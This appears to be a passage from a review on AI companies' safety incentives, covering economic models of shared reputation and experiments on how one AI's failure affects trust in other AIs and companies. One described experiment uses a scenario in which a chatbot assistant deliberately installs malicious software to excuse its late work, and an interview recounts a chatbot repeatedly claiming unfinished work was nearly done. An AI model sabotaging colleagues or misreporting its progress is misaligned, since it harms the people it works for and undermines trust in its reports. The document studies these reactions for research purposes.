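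The result also depends on what buyers can infer from success and failure. In an earlier draft, Neeman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of industry. In the first, a good product proves that its maker has rare know-how, and a shared reputation helps if buyers already think most firms are competent. In the second, a bad product proves that its maker is incompetent, and a shared reputation helps if buyers think few firms are competent. AI safety seems closer to the second kind, so a shared reputation would make developers more careful mainly if the public already distrusted most of them.

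*Collective Quality* (Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago, 2024) models a market in which outside inspectors or certifiers identify some of the good products, and buyers judge the rest by the group they come from. In this model, quality can be higher when producers share a reputation than when each has its own, although groups that share one tend to break up.

### A developer and its competing deployers

Much AI reaches the public through deployers, so customers may blame a company that did not build the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. In the paper's example, the deployers are travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. A customer asks about cancelling a booking, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers.

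The companies act in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to invest in further safety training for its own version.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Using the model makes production cheaper but causes accidents, which cost the deployer money through lost reputation or penalties. A deployer's total cost per unit of output is

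a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety-training data that the developer collects and k is the amount that the deployer adds. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, allows for the fact that the developer's data suits the deployer's task less well. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the deployer's own. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, while b sets the size of the cost that more data can reduce. The exponent β determines how fast that cost falls. If β is 0.5, a deployer has to quadruple its effective data, k + n^ρ, to halve it.

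Each deployer adds data until one more example would cost more than it saves. When the developer invests more, deployers add less data, but the effective total never falls.

Deployers invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because part of each one's gain comes from its rivals. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more and its competitors sell less. For five deployers whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the deployer that makes it as to the industry. If β is 0.5, each deployer aims for about 75% more effective data than the industry optimum. The same thing happens in the five-developer illustration when customers move to rivals.

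The five deployers in this example invest more than the industry optimum, but consumers also gain when deployers' costs fall, and once those gains count, the deployers invest slightly too little. If their products were much closer substitutes, they would invest too much by that measure too. Competition also reduces each deployer's profit, so adding more deployers makes each one aim for less safety, though still more than the industry optimum.

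The developer, by contrast, loses no reputation when a deployer's chatbot fails. It invests in safety only because deployers will pay more for a safer model, and it has to share that gain with them. If it charges a subscription and has the same bargaining power as each deployer, it keeps half of the gain, so it will turn down an improvement that costs 60 and would save its deployers 100 in safety work. The deployers would be better off if they jointly paid for the improvement, but each bargains alone, and only after the developer has decided.

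In this model, the developer always invests less in safety than the industry optimum if deployers do some of the safety work. If the developer does all of it, it may invest too little or too much, since competing deployers will pay more for safety than it is worth to the industry. A developer with many deployers has more reason to improve its AI model, because one improvement benefits all of them.

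Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only less serious errors that become rarer with more training data. The main model also leaves out most kinds of spillover. Only deployers suffer reputational losses, and each suffers them only from its own accidents. A customer who sees one travel agency's chatbot fail does not lose trust in another agency that uses the same AI model. If customers did, each deployer could free-ride on the others' care, and the finding that deployers invest above the industry optimum might no longer hold.

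In an extension, the developer is also liable for accidents. New liability gives the companies more to gain from preventing accidents but makes the business less profitable, so they have less reason to invest in it. Safety investment rises if better training can avoid most of the new cost, and may fall otherwise. If a regulator instead shifts part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, safety investment does not change, because the developer recovers the money through higher fees.

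A loss of reputation that grew with the number of accidents would enter Tsoy's formulas the same way liability does. Investment would stay the same if customers blamed the developer instead of the deployer, but it could rise if they blamed both, because the developer's loss would add to the deployer's.

Tsoy also sketches a market with several developers and concludes that competition would lower fees without changing safety investment. In that sketch, however, deployers choose a developer before it decides how much to invest in safety. A developer therefore cannot win customers by being safer than its rivals, and that is the main way a good reputation would benefit it.

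### When market forces are enough

Askell and colleagues argue that the market alone can make companies careful only if customers can recognise and avoid unsafe products, companies value their long-term reputation, and companies know how safe their own products are.

The apple growers in Winfree and McCluskey's model don't meet the condition about customers' knowledge, because buyers know the group's record but not each grower's. Better labelling would help the growers, but it would not fix the developer's underinvestment in Tsoy's model, where every company already knows how safety spending affects accident costs. This underinvestment results from how developers and deployers divide the gains. Joint funding of safety work would address this more directly, as would the developer subsidy that Tsoy suggests.

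Fear of losing its reputation will not make a developer fix a danger it doesn't know about. Some companies may also be in too much of a hurry to care about their long-term reputation. Askell and colleagues argue that being first to market could be worth enough to make developers cut corners, though they acknowledge that companies that enter later often do better.

They assume for much of their analysis that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but it gives something close to a worst case, because the other motives of the people who run and work for AI companies, such as wanting to benefit others, will generally favour more care. The other models in this section leave such motives out or, like Tirole's, treat them as fixed. These models may therefore understate how much developers spend on safety, but they can still indicate whether a shared reputation would raise or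 lower that spending.

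## Experiments on whether one AI's failure lowers trust in other AIs

In models of shared reputation, a developer has much less reason to take care when buyers cannot tell it from its rivals. Experiments can test how well people make that distinction. Participants are randomly assigned to see either a failure or something different, so a reliable difference in their later answers must come from what they saw. In most experiments so far, people read about a failure and then rated a second AI. In a few, they worked with an AI that made mistakes and decided whether to keep relying on it.

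### A benefits algorithm in Arkansas

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 preregistered studies of AI failures in government, with 3,724 participants.

In the first study, 205 Americans read a news story adapted from a real case. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state recalculated her hours and cut them to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half read that a person had. Those who read about the algorithm then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). Those who read about the person rated a person doing the same job in Kentucky.

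The Kentucky algorithm's average rating was 5.32, and the Kentucky official's was 4.84. The effect size (Cohen's d), which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.36. This means an average participant in the algorithm group gave a higher rating than about 64% of the other group. The effect was almost the same with other cases and other people. It was 0.35 in a representative sample of 300 Americans and 0.34 among 202 people who had trained or worked in computing or high technology, so a technical background apparently did not make people more discriminating.

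These figures do not show how much trust fell, because each study compared a failed algorithm with a failed person and none had a group that read about no failure. Participants may have generalised more from the algorithm's failure, or they may have thought from the start that algorithms are bad at this kind of work. In several later studies, Longoni and colleagues told all participants that between 35% and 40% of such benefit calculations are wrong on average. The gap remained, but this only partly rules out the second explanation, because participants were not given separate error rates for algorithms and people.

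The news story also left out who had built either algorithm. Some participants may have assumed that one contractor supplied both states, which would make their inference reasonable. Longoni and colleagues think the real systems are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies either build their own or hire various outside firms.

### Do people think all AIs are alike?

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to perceived similarity. People tend to see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own, and AI systems are an extreme case of such a group. In one study, 502 participants read about a failure in calculating unemployment benefits and later rated how similar the algorithms (or the people) doing such work were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46, a large difference (d = 0.96). These ratings statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point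 gap in expected failure. Participants who scored higher on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised just as much as those who scored lower.

Participants judged the second algorithm before rating how similar it was to the first, which weakens that analysis. Someone who had just predicted that the second algorithm would also fail may have called the two similar to be consistent.

A further study with 403 participants varied how similar the systems seemed. Some participants read that different states used different contractors, and that the resulting algorithms had too little in common to be easily grouped together. This message lowered expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about half a standard deviation, and the rating was no longer significantly higher than that for a second person. The same message about people made almost no difference (4.39 without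 it and 4.45 with it). The message should not have changed a general dislike of algorithms, so at least part of the original effect came from treating algorithms as a single group.

This result is relevant to competition between developers, since "different contractors" is close to "different companies". It suggests that a rival can limit the damage from another developer's failure by explaining how its own system differs. But besides naming a different supplier, the message practically told participants what to conclude, and it came from researchers who had nothing to sell. Customers would probably be more sceptical of a developer that announced, the day after a competitor's scandal, that its own chatbot was nothing like the competitor's.

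Human oversight also removed the gap between algorithms and people. In a study of 304 people, participants expected less failure from a second algorithm when a person would make the final decision (4.30) than when the algorithm decided alone (5.39). This is weaker evidence about similarity, because participants could have thought the two algorithms identical and still expected the person to catch errors. The gap was wider among participants who felt less comfortable with new technology, and it disappeared among the most comfortable.

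*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirms the basic effect but explains it differently. In four experiments in different settings, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Earlier research cited by Longoni and colleagues fits this account. It found that people who watch an adviser make mistakes usually lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a human, but not if the algorithm can learn.

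The two explanations imply different remedies. If people think all AIs are alike, a careful developer should stress how its system differs from others. If they think AIs never learn, the developer should show how it corrects mistakes, an approach that would also help the company whose product failed. Both beliefs could contribute to the loss of trust, and no experiment has yet tested them against each other.

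### From one chatbot to all AIs

*The AI Double Standard* includes a comparison group that Longoni and colleagues left out, who read about an assistant that did nothing wrong. In the first of its two preregistered experiments, 720 Americans read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. The assistant was a chatbot for some participants and a human for others. In the immoral version, it deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could blame the damage for its own late work. This disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated that assistant and assistants of the same kind (chatbot or human) in general.

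The main measure was how likely participants thought each was to act immorally, for instance by doing something illegal against orders. The second experiment, with 684 people, made the individual less typical of the group. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, which the researchers picked because it sounded neither strongly human nor strongly artificial. Participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants. The table shows how much higher the ratings were, on a 1-to-7 scale, after the immoral act than after the neutral one.

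| Who acted, and the group participants rated | Rise for the individual | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share of the individual's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot; chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human; human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Ezal the AI; all AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Ezal the human; all humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

In the first experiment, the effect on the group did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans, but the difference was fairly close to significance (p = 0.07), so the result is only weak evidence that the two effects are equal. In the second, the AI's conduct clearly damaged the reputation of AIs in general, while the human's conduct had no detectable effect on the reputation of humans in general.

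The researchers measured the size of these effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. In the first experiment, the assistant's conduct explained 13% of the variation in how immoral the group seemed, 6% in how likely it seemed to act well, and 2% in how much moral concern it seemed to deserve. In the second experiment, the figures were 6%, 1% and 3%. The extra harm to AIs compared with humans in the second experiment explained about 4% of the variation in each of the first two ratings and less than 1% in the third.

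*The AI Double Standard* offers the same explanation as Longoni and colleagues, that people see AIs as more alike than humans, but its experiments did not test that explanation. The result may also be less of a double standard than the title implies. Everyone already knows that some people are dishonest, so one more dishonest office worker is no reason to think worse of people in general. Many participants may not have known that an AI assistant could sabotage its colleagues on purpose, so learning that one had done so gave them some evidence about what other AIs might do. By Bayes' rule, the same event should change a vague opinion more than a settled one. If this explains the result, spillover to AI in general should shrink as people gain experience of AI, and later scandals should do less damage to the whole industry than the first.

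The scenario was also unusual in that the chatbot acted out of something like laziness and malice. A chatbot that gives wrong answers or insults people, as Grok did, might produce different results. Both experiments also lost many participants, who either failed the attention and comprehension checks or did not finish.

### Working with several algorithms

In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) studied failures that people experienced directly rather than read about. Participants carried out several tasks with the help of different algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* summarises the study as finding that people who had seen one algorithm perform badly were less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that a bad experience lowers what they call human-AI collective efficacy, roughly a person's belief that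 people and AI can do good work together. They also examined whether divergent thinking, the habit of looking for many different solutions, changes the effect.

If the mechanism proposed in *One Bad Apple* is correct, the usual defence against a competitor's scandal, telling customers that your product is different, would not work very well because it doesn't restore their confidence that working with an AI is worth the effort. The study is a short conference paper, and it provides better evidence that the effect can reach unrelated algorithms than of its size.

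### Several functions of one AI

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* is the closest experimental test of spillover between different functions of one AI product. In the experiment, 240 Americans worked with one AI on three tasks. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning one-day trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

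Each participant did ten rounds of every task, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person. In each round they chose whether to answer for themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct solution. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance. The experiment recorded 7,200 choices in total.

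Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's chance of being right started the following task with an estimate 3.0 points higher, or 4.3 points higher under a simpler statistical method. Two people who finished the grammar task giving the AI a 35% and a 75% chance of being right would therefore begin the travel task about 12 to 17 points apart, before seeing any itineraries.

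This opinion then affected whether participants let the AI answer. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that a starting belief 12 to 17 points lower would reduce the share who did so from 50% to about 43 to 45%, a modest change in use for a large difference in first impressions. The effect could last for some time, because participants revised their beliefs only about half as fast as they should have under Bayes' rule.

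The experiment comes closer than the others to within-company spillover because the same AI performed every task. Participants also saw its mistakes firsthand, and the researchers recorded their choices as well as their opinions. But the failures were ordinary errors rather than scandals, the experiment took place in one sitting, and the AI wasn't linked to a company. A chatbot and a coding agent sold under one name are more distinct than two tasks in the same window, so the spillover between them may well be smaller.

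The figures also have two limitations. First, people who generally trust machines will tend to rate the AI highly in every task, which could produce some of the link between their beliefs about it in one task and the next. However, the researchers adjusted for stable differences between participants, and the AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task also predicted participants' starting belief in the next one, through what they had come to think of the AI. Second, grammar was always the task with 30% accuracy, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a bad performance from the effect of doing the grammar task first.

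The researchers also seem too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. Participants knew they were dealing with one AI and had no way of knowing that its accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in the next. A system that fails at grammar may be poor at other tasks too, so some inference is sensible. The experiment measures how much people infer, but whether they infer too much depends on how closely the abilities of real AI systems are correlated.

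In *Mind the Gap!*, an earlier experiment with a real language model, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked bilingual people to write two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish, with an AI writing assistant. Those who started in Spanish, a language in which such models tend to be weaker, then used the assistant less in English. There was also some evidence that those who started in English then used the assistant more in Spanish. The change in use had no measurable effect on how much money the advertisements raised from a second group of participants.

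Biswas and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, by Erlei and other colleagues, people could hand two separate prediction tasks to an AI that predicted better than they did. When the AI made systematic errors in one task, people also handed over less of the other task and so lost the benefit of its good predictions. In the second experiment, by a different team, people decided how far to trust an AI on unfamiliar material from how well it did on material they knew. This is natural when they can't check the unfamiliar answers, but it means that a developer's most easily checked product could set the reputation of products whose faults customers rarely see.

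### Experts who tell the parts apart

Researchers studying automation in aircraft and cars have asked a similar question. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguishes two reactions to the failure of one automated component, such as a car's adaptive cruise control. A driver with component-specific trust loses confidence only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also loses confidence in the car's other automated functions.

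Experienced fighter pilots seem to judge each drone separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports an experiment in which pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. Earlier research had suggested that the unreliable drone would reduce their trust in the others, but the experiment found no significant effect. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, or people who know a system well may be able to judge its parts separately.

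The pilots' result appears to conflict with Longoni and colleagues' finding that technology workers generalised as much as everyone else. But the technology workers had only a general knowledge of computing and knew nothing about the two benefits algorithms in the studies, whereas the pilots could watch each drone perform. Knowledge of the particular product may matter more than knowledge of AI. If so, a software company that tests several models before choosing one should be less prone to spillover than a casual user who has tried only one chatbot.

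### No experiment has compared companies

None of these experiments varies whether the second AI comes from the same company as the first, and no other published experiment appears to do so. That comparison would best separate within-company spillover from cross-company spillover. In these experiments, the second AI is either the same system doing another task, an algorithm whose maker participants don't know, or AI in general. Comparing results across the experiments can't fill the gap, because one measures expected errors, another moral character, and a third willingness to delegate.

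In a simple experiment, participants would read either that one developer's chatbot had failed or a neutral story about it. Each would then choose whether to use one randomly assigned product: the same developer's coding agent, a rival's chatbot or a rival's coding agent. If use fell only for the developer's coding agent, the spillover would be within the company, and the developer would bear all of the damage. If use of all three fell equally, the damage would be to AI in general, and rivals would share it. The rival's chatbot might also gain users. Another version could tell some participants that the developer's two products run on different base models, to test whether people care about the shared technology or only the shared name. Experiments on ordinary brands have varied some of these factors, but mostly for products without a base model.

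In their one study that involved brands, Longoni and colleagues found that people expected a second algorithm to repeat a failure (5.14 out of 7) more than they expected a second brand to (4.21). This suggests that news coverage of "an AI" that failed harms competitors more than coverage of a named company that failed. It doesn't show what happens when a story identifies both the AI and the company, as most stories about chatbots do.

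### Why stated trust may not predict use

Most of these results are ratings that people gave minutes after reading about a failure. These probably exaggerate the effect on behaviour in some respects. The story draws participants' attention to one failure and leaves out what they might gain from the second AI. Participants also lose nothing by changing a rating, whereas people who give up a useful product lose its benefits. Some participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly.

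Even in the experiments, the effect is not always strong enough to change what people say they would do. Longoni and colleagues asked 299 Americans whether they would apply for disability benefits if they needed them and their state used an algorithm. Participants who had read about an algorithm's failure in Michigan were less inclined to apply than those who had read about a person's failure, but the effect was small (d = 0.27), and their average answer was still on the "likely to apply" side of the scale. People who need disability benefits cannot get them elsewhere. The effect on intentions was about twice as large for family benefits and for help with consumer complaints, and in the complaints study the average answer moved slightly to the "would not submit" side.

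Interviews with regular users show that people can keep using chatbots without trusting them. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her far more in other parts of her life. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a key figure in some investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

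Most of the participants Beacock and colleagues interviewed were also very sceptical of AI's effects on society but did not plan to use it less. Spillover to AI in general could therefore be large in opinion surveys and barely affect a developer's revenue. However, the researchers interviewed only people who still used AI daily, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped because of a failure. Several of the researchers also worked for Google, which sells its own chatbot.

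Ratings could understate the effect too. Reading about a stranger's benefits is much milder than losing one's own files to an AI agent. In the experiments where people worked with a faulty AI, they used it less, but they could do the task themselves and gave up little by doing so. For someone who depends on a chatbot at work, the realistic alternative is often a competitor's chatbot, which no experiment here offered.

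A developer's income may depend most on the decisions of deployers and other businesses. A company choosing a model can run its own tests, which should protect it from generalising crudely from one AI's failure to other AIs. But it also has to answer to customers and insurers who may have read only the headlines. None of these experiments studied people choosing a model for a company.

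## Experiments on brands and blame

Consumer researchers have studied scandals at named companies, which the experiments on AI mostly left out. They have looked at which rivals a scandal affects, whether it spreads to the company's other products, and whom people blame when an algorithm makes a mistake. Most of their experiments used ordinary goods and services, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

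### Which rivals a scandal reaches

*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on when a brand's scandal damages its product category and competing brands. The scandal lowered people's opinion of the category when the brand was typical of it, meaning one of the first examples people think of. It lowered their opinion of a rival when the rival resembled the brand in the scandal.

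On this account, a scandal involving the market leader's chatbot should do wide damage, because many people see that product as the typical chatbot. General-purpose chatbots from other developers would suffer most, and AI systems that read X-rays much less. The failure of a little-known product from the same company, such as a tool for screening job applicants, should hardly affect rivals, because most people don't see it as typical of any category.

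An experiment with restaurants suggests the opposite for little-known brands. Washington State University's *Food safety crises at smaller restaurant chains can hurt giants* describes how participants learned of a food-poisoning outbreak at one restaurant and then said whether they would visit others. An outbreak at a well-known fast-food chain made them reluctant to visit its direct competitor but had little effect on less well-known chains. An outbreak at a little-known chain made them reluctant to visit both little-known and well-known competitors, and even Outback Steakhouse, a different kind of restaurant.

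Perhaps people who know nothing about a brand except that it is a restaurant take its failure as evidence about restaurants in general, whereas they can blame a failure at McDonald's on McDonald's itself. The type of hazard may matter too, since food poisoning can happen at any restaurant. If the restaurant result holds for AI, a failure of an obscure company's chatbot could hurt the leading developers more than their failures would hurt that company. The obscure company has few sales to lose, so most of the damage would fall on companies that had no say in how it tested the chatbot. Those companies would therefore have a reason to help pay for the testing.

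Roehm and Tybout also found that a rival's denial helps if people have already extended the scandal to the rival, but backfires if they haven't, because it suggests a connection they had not made. This is consistent with Longoni and colleagues' finding that people expected fewer failures from a second algorithm after reading that it came from a different contractor, since most participants in that study probably suspected the second algorithm already.

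If a competitor's chatbot praises Hitler, some of a developer's customers will probably connect the developer with the scandal and others will not. It would be safer for the developer to answer the business customers who ask than to issue a public denial, which would also reach customers who had not made the connection.

### From a little-known product to the main one

*Negative spillover in brand portfolios* (Lei, Dawar and Lemmink, 2008) studied spillover between brands owned by one company. Its two experiments showed that the size of the spillover depends on the strength and direction of the association between the brands. Someone may think of brand B whenever they hear of brand A, but seldom think of A when they hear of B. The strength in each direction depends on how many associations each brand has and how readily those associations come to mind.

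Spillover should be stronger from a little-known product to a famous one than the reverse. Suppose a developer sells a famous chatbot and a little-known screening tool. Most people know only that the tool comes from the company that makes the chatbot, so news of the tool's failure makes them think of the chatbot. They associate the chatbot with many other things, including homework, office work and the company's chief executive, so news of its failure is less likely to make them think of the tool.

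The difference could shrink by the time somebody buys the tool. An employer considering the tool will probably think of the chatbot and may remember the scandal. A developer's minor products could therefore lose sales long after a failure of its main product, even if nobody connected them when the news broke.

Lei and colleagues' results support Hakenes and Peitz's assumption that a fault in a small product endangers the sales of a large one with the same name, at least if the fault reaches the news. But Roehm and Tybout's results suggest that the harm would fall largely on the developer rather than on other companies.

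Distinct branding can weaken the association between a company's products. *MIT Sloan Management Review* describes research on the Audi 5000, a car that reportedly accelerated suddenly. The problem harmed the Audi 4000 more than the Audi Quattro, which the researchers attributed to the Quattro's different branding and marketing. A developer could try to protect its chatbot by giving a risky new agent an unrelated name, though this would work less well if news reports named the developer.

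### Errors by algorithms and errors by employees

People tend to judge a company less harshly when an algorithm makes a mistake than when an employee makes the same one. Srinivasan and Abi (2021) found this in *When Algorithms Fail*, which reports eight experiments and a preliminary study. The preliminary study is the most useful for measuring the loss because some participants read about no error. It asked 403 adults to rate an investment company. When the company relied on employees, its average rating was 5.31 without an error and 3.63 after an error that lost customers money. When it relied on an algorithm, the ratings were 5.55 and 4.55. The algorithm's error therefore lowered the rating by about 60% as much as the employee's (1.00 points compared with 1.68).

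The difference also affected behavior. In one experiment, 157 participants read that an electronics retailer had run a charity appeal with an offensive headline about a "Chinese virus". They could then give up to 150 cents of their own pay to the charity through the retailer. Those who read that an algorithm had designed the advertisement gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents among those who read that managers had designed it. In another experiment, participants offered more career advice to a website after an algorithm's error (3.2 suggestions) than after an employee's (2.5).

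Srinivasan and Abi attribute the leniency to a belief that algorithms have less capacity to think, plan and intend. After reading about a defect in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control, 251 participants rated this capacity at 3.65 out of 7 for an algorithm and 4.87 for employees. They also held the algorithm less responsible than employees (4.53 against 5.11). The ratings explained only part of the difference in attitudes to the company.

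If this explanation is right, leniency should disappear when the algorithm seems more human. The table gives average ratings of the company from several of these experiments, with higher numbers meaning a better opinion.

| What went wrong | Algorithm's error | Person's error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses; ordinary algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses; algorithm named Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
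| Offensive posts on Twitter; ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter; machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Bad fashion advice; no interaction with customers | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Bad fashion advice; interaction with customers | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| University admissions; error over test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions; error over personality | 3.76 | 4.28 |

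People judged the company less harshly for an algorithm's error than for a human's, but this advantage disappeared when the algorithm had a human name, used machine learning or was interactive. They were significantly harsher about the algorithm's error only in the admissions experiment, when the algorithm had judged applicants' personality, a subjective task that many people think a machine shouldn't do.

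Today's chatbots learn from data, converse with users and often give advice on personal matters, and some have human names. Their developers should therefore expect little of the leniency that people showed towards plain algorithms. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who now talk to AI systems every day may credit them with more ability to think and plan than the participants did.

People may also be less lenient towards developers than towards deployers. An investment firm or a university can seem like a victim of its own software, but an AI company has no other product to show its competence. None of these experiments tested a company whose main business was the algorithm that failed.

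Longoni and colleagues found that people generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Taken with the earlier results, this means that when a plain algorithm fails, the deployer may lose less trust than if a person had failed, while other companies' algorithms may lose more. That would weaken the deployer's incentive to check its software, but no experiment has measured both effects after the same failure.

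How a company promises to prevent another error can also change what people think of it. In a further experiment, 368 participants read that Fiat Chrysler would respond to the cruise-control defect with more supervision, either by people or by technology. After an algorithm's error, participants rated the company 4.71 if it promised technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised human supervision. After an employee's error, the ratings were 4.15 for technological supervision and 4.63 for human supervision.

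Srinivasan and Abi advise companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm fails, but one experiment is limited evidence for that advice. Longoni and colleagues found that people expected fewer errors when a person made the final decision, so customers might prefer a supervised product while thinking worse of a company that added supervision only after a failure. If the advice is sound, a developer would get little credit for hiring human reviewers, even where they were the best way to prevent harm.

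### Whether a human-like AI takes the blame

A developer might hope that people will blame a human-like AI instead of its maker. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found some evidence that they do, but the result depended on how participants recorded their answers.

In the first of three studies, 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo service that labelled African Americans as gorillas. They divided responsibility, as percentages, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated, from 1 to 7, the AI's mental abilities, such as planning and feeling. Each additional point on that scale was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. This is only a correlation, and people who see a mind in an AI may differ in other ways.

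The second study varied the description of the AI. Some of its 163 participants read about a system called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and *Star Wars*. They blamed the AI more than participants who read about one without a name or hobbies. But in this study participants rated each party separately, and those who read about Tay did not blame the company significantly less.

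In the third study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time after an AI that chose children's videos had shown violent ones to a three-year-old. They gave the company a smaller share when the AI was "Tony", who liked playing the guitar, than when it had no personality. The difference was just significant in a one-sided test, which looked only for a decrease (p = 0.045), but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09.

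When shares of blame must add up to 100%, blaming the AI more means blaming someone else less, but customers can think worse of both the AI and the company. The separate ratings are therefore a better guide to a developer's reputation, and they don't clearly show that blaming the AI protects it. Even with the fixed total, participants assigned more blame to the company than to the AI. Srinivasan and Abi's experiment with "Charles" suggests that a human name may hurt the company. Participants rated the company lower and gave less to charity through it, 160 cents out of a possible 500 compared with 205 when the algorithm had no name.

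### Self-driving cars and the companies behind them

Researchers studying self-driving cars have examined more directly how blame reaches companies. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to investigate a crash at a busy junction. Either a self-driving car or a taxi with a human driver had hit another car and injured its driver. Participants rated blame from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely), first after a short description and again after five further pieces of evidence.

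Participants at first blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the human driver (64.0 points against 59.8), and after the evidence they blamed the two about equally. They blamed the taxi company much more if the car drove itself (68.4) than if a person was driving (34.8), a difference of about one standard deviation. They also gave the self-driving car's manufacturer 65.7 points and its programmer 70.9, but gave the human driver's instructor only 21.1.

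This seems to contradict Srinivasan and Abi, who found that people viewed companies more favorably when an algorithm, rather than a person, was at fault. Much of the difference is probably due to which humans the algorithm was compared with. A taxi driver can be blamed personally, but Srinivasan and Abi described mistakes by a company's managers or employees, whom people may hardly distinguish from the company. Srinivasan and Abi also measured overall opinion of a brand rather than blame for a single crash.

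In Stojilović and colleagues' scenario, the taxi company resembles a deployer and the manufacturer a developer. Participants blamed both heavily. They rated each separately, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less. In an extension of Tsoy's model, safety investment could rise if customers blamed both companies, and the crash experiment makes it more plausible that they would. However, the researchers asked participants explicitly about the manufacturer. A customer who gets bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot may never wonder who built the model.

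Whether the driver or car had tried to prevent the crash was one of the five pieces of evidence, and participants put considerably less blame on those that had. Of the study's 64 combinations of driver and evidence, the 14 that drew the most blame all involved a driver or car that had made no such effort. The experiment examined only attempts to avoid the crash itself, so it leaves open whether a company's testing beforehand might also reduce blame.

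People's expectations of a technology also affect how much they blame it. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people in Britain six traffic incidents, each with three degrees of severity. In five of the six, participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver and trusted it less. They blamed the human driver more in the other incident, where a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. A follow-up experiment indicated that this was because they thought a person could better foresee the danger. So people seem to blame whichever driver they think should have avoided the accident. By that logic, a developer that exaggerates what its AI can do will face more blame when the AI fails.

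### A developer with a reputation for safety

Hang and Chen (2024), in *Ambivalence and irresponsibility*, found that a strong reputation for social responsibility can hurt a company that behaves irresponsibly. They analyzed 1.1 million tweets and ran three laboratory experiments on about 1,500 people. When a company with such a reputation did something irresponsible, people had more mixed feelings about it than about other companies. Those with more mixed feelings judged the misconduct more severe, and the company tended to lose more of its reputation. Managers often hope for the opposite, that the public will give a respected company the benefit of the doubt.

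A respected company can lose more reputation from a failure than a less respected one and still end up better regarded, because it started higher. For safety incentives, the size of the loss matters more than the final reputation, because the loss is what the company could avoid by preventing the failure.

Not everyone reacts this way. Chen, Hang and colleagues, in *Can corporate social reporting mitigate reputational risk?*, found that people with very mixed feelings largely ignored a company's good record and concentrated on the bad event. People with few mixed feelings took the record into account and tended to hold the company less responsible, which reduced the harm to its reputation.

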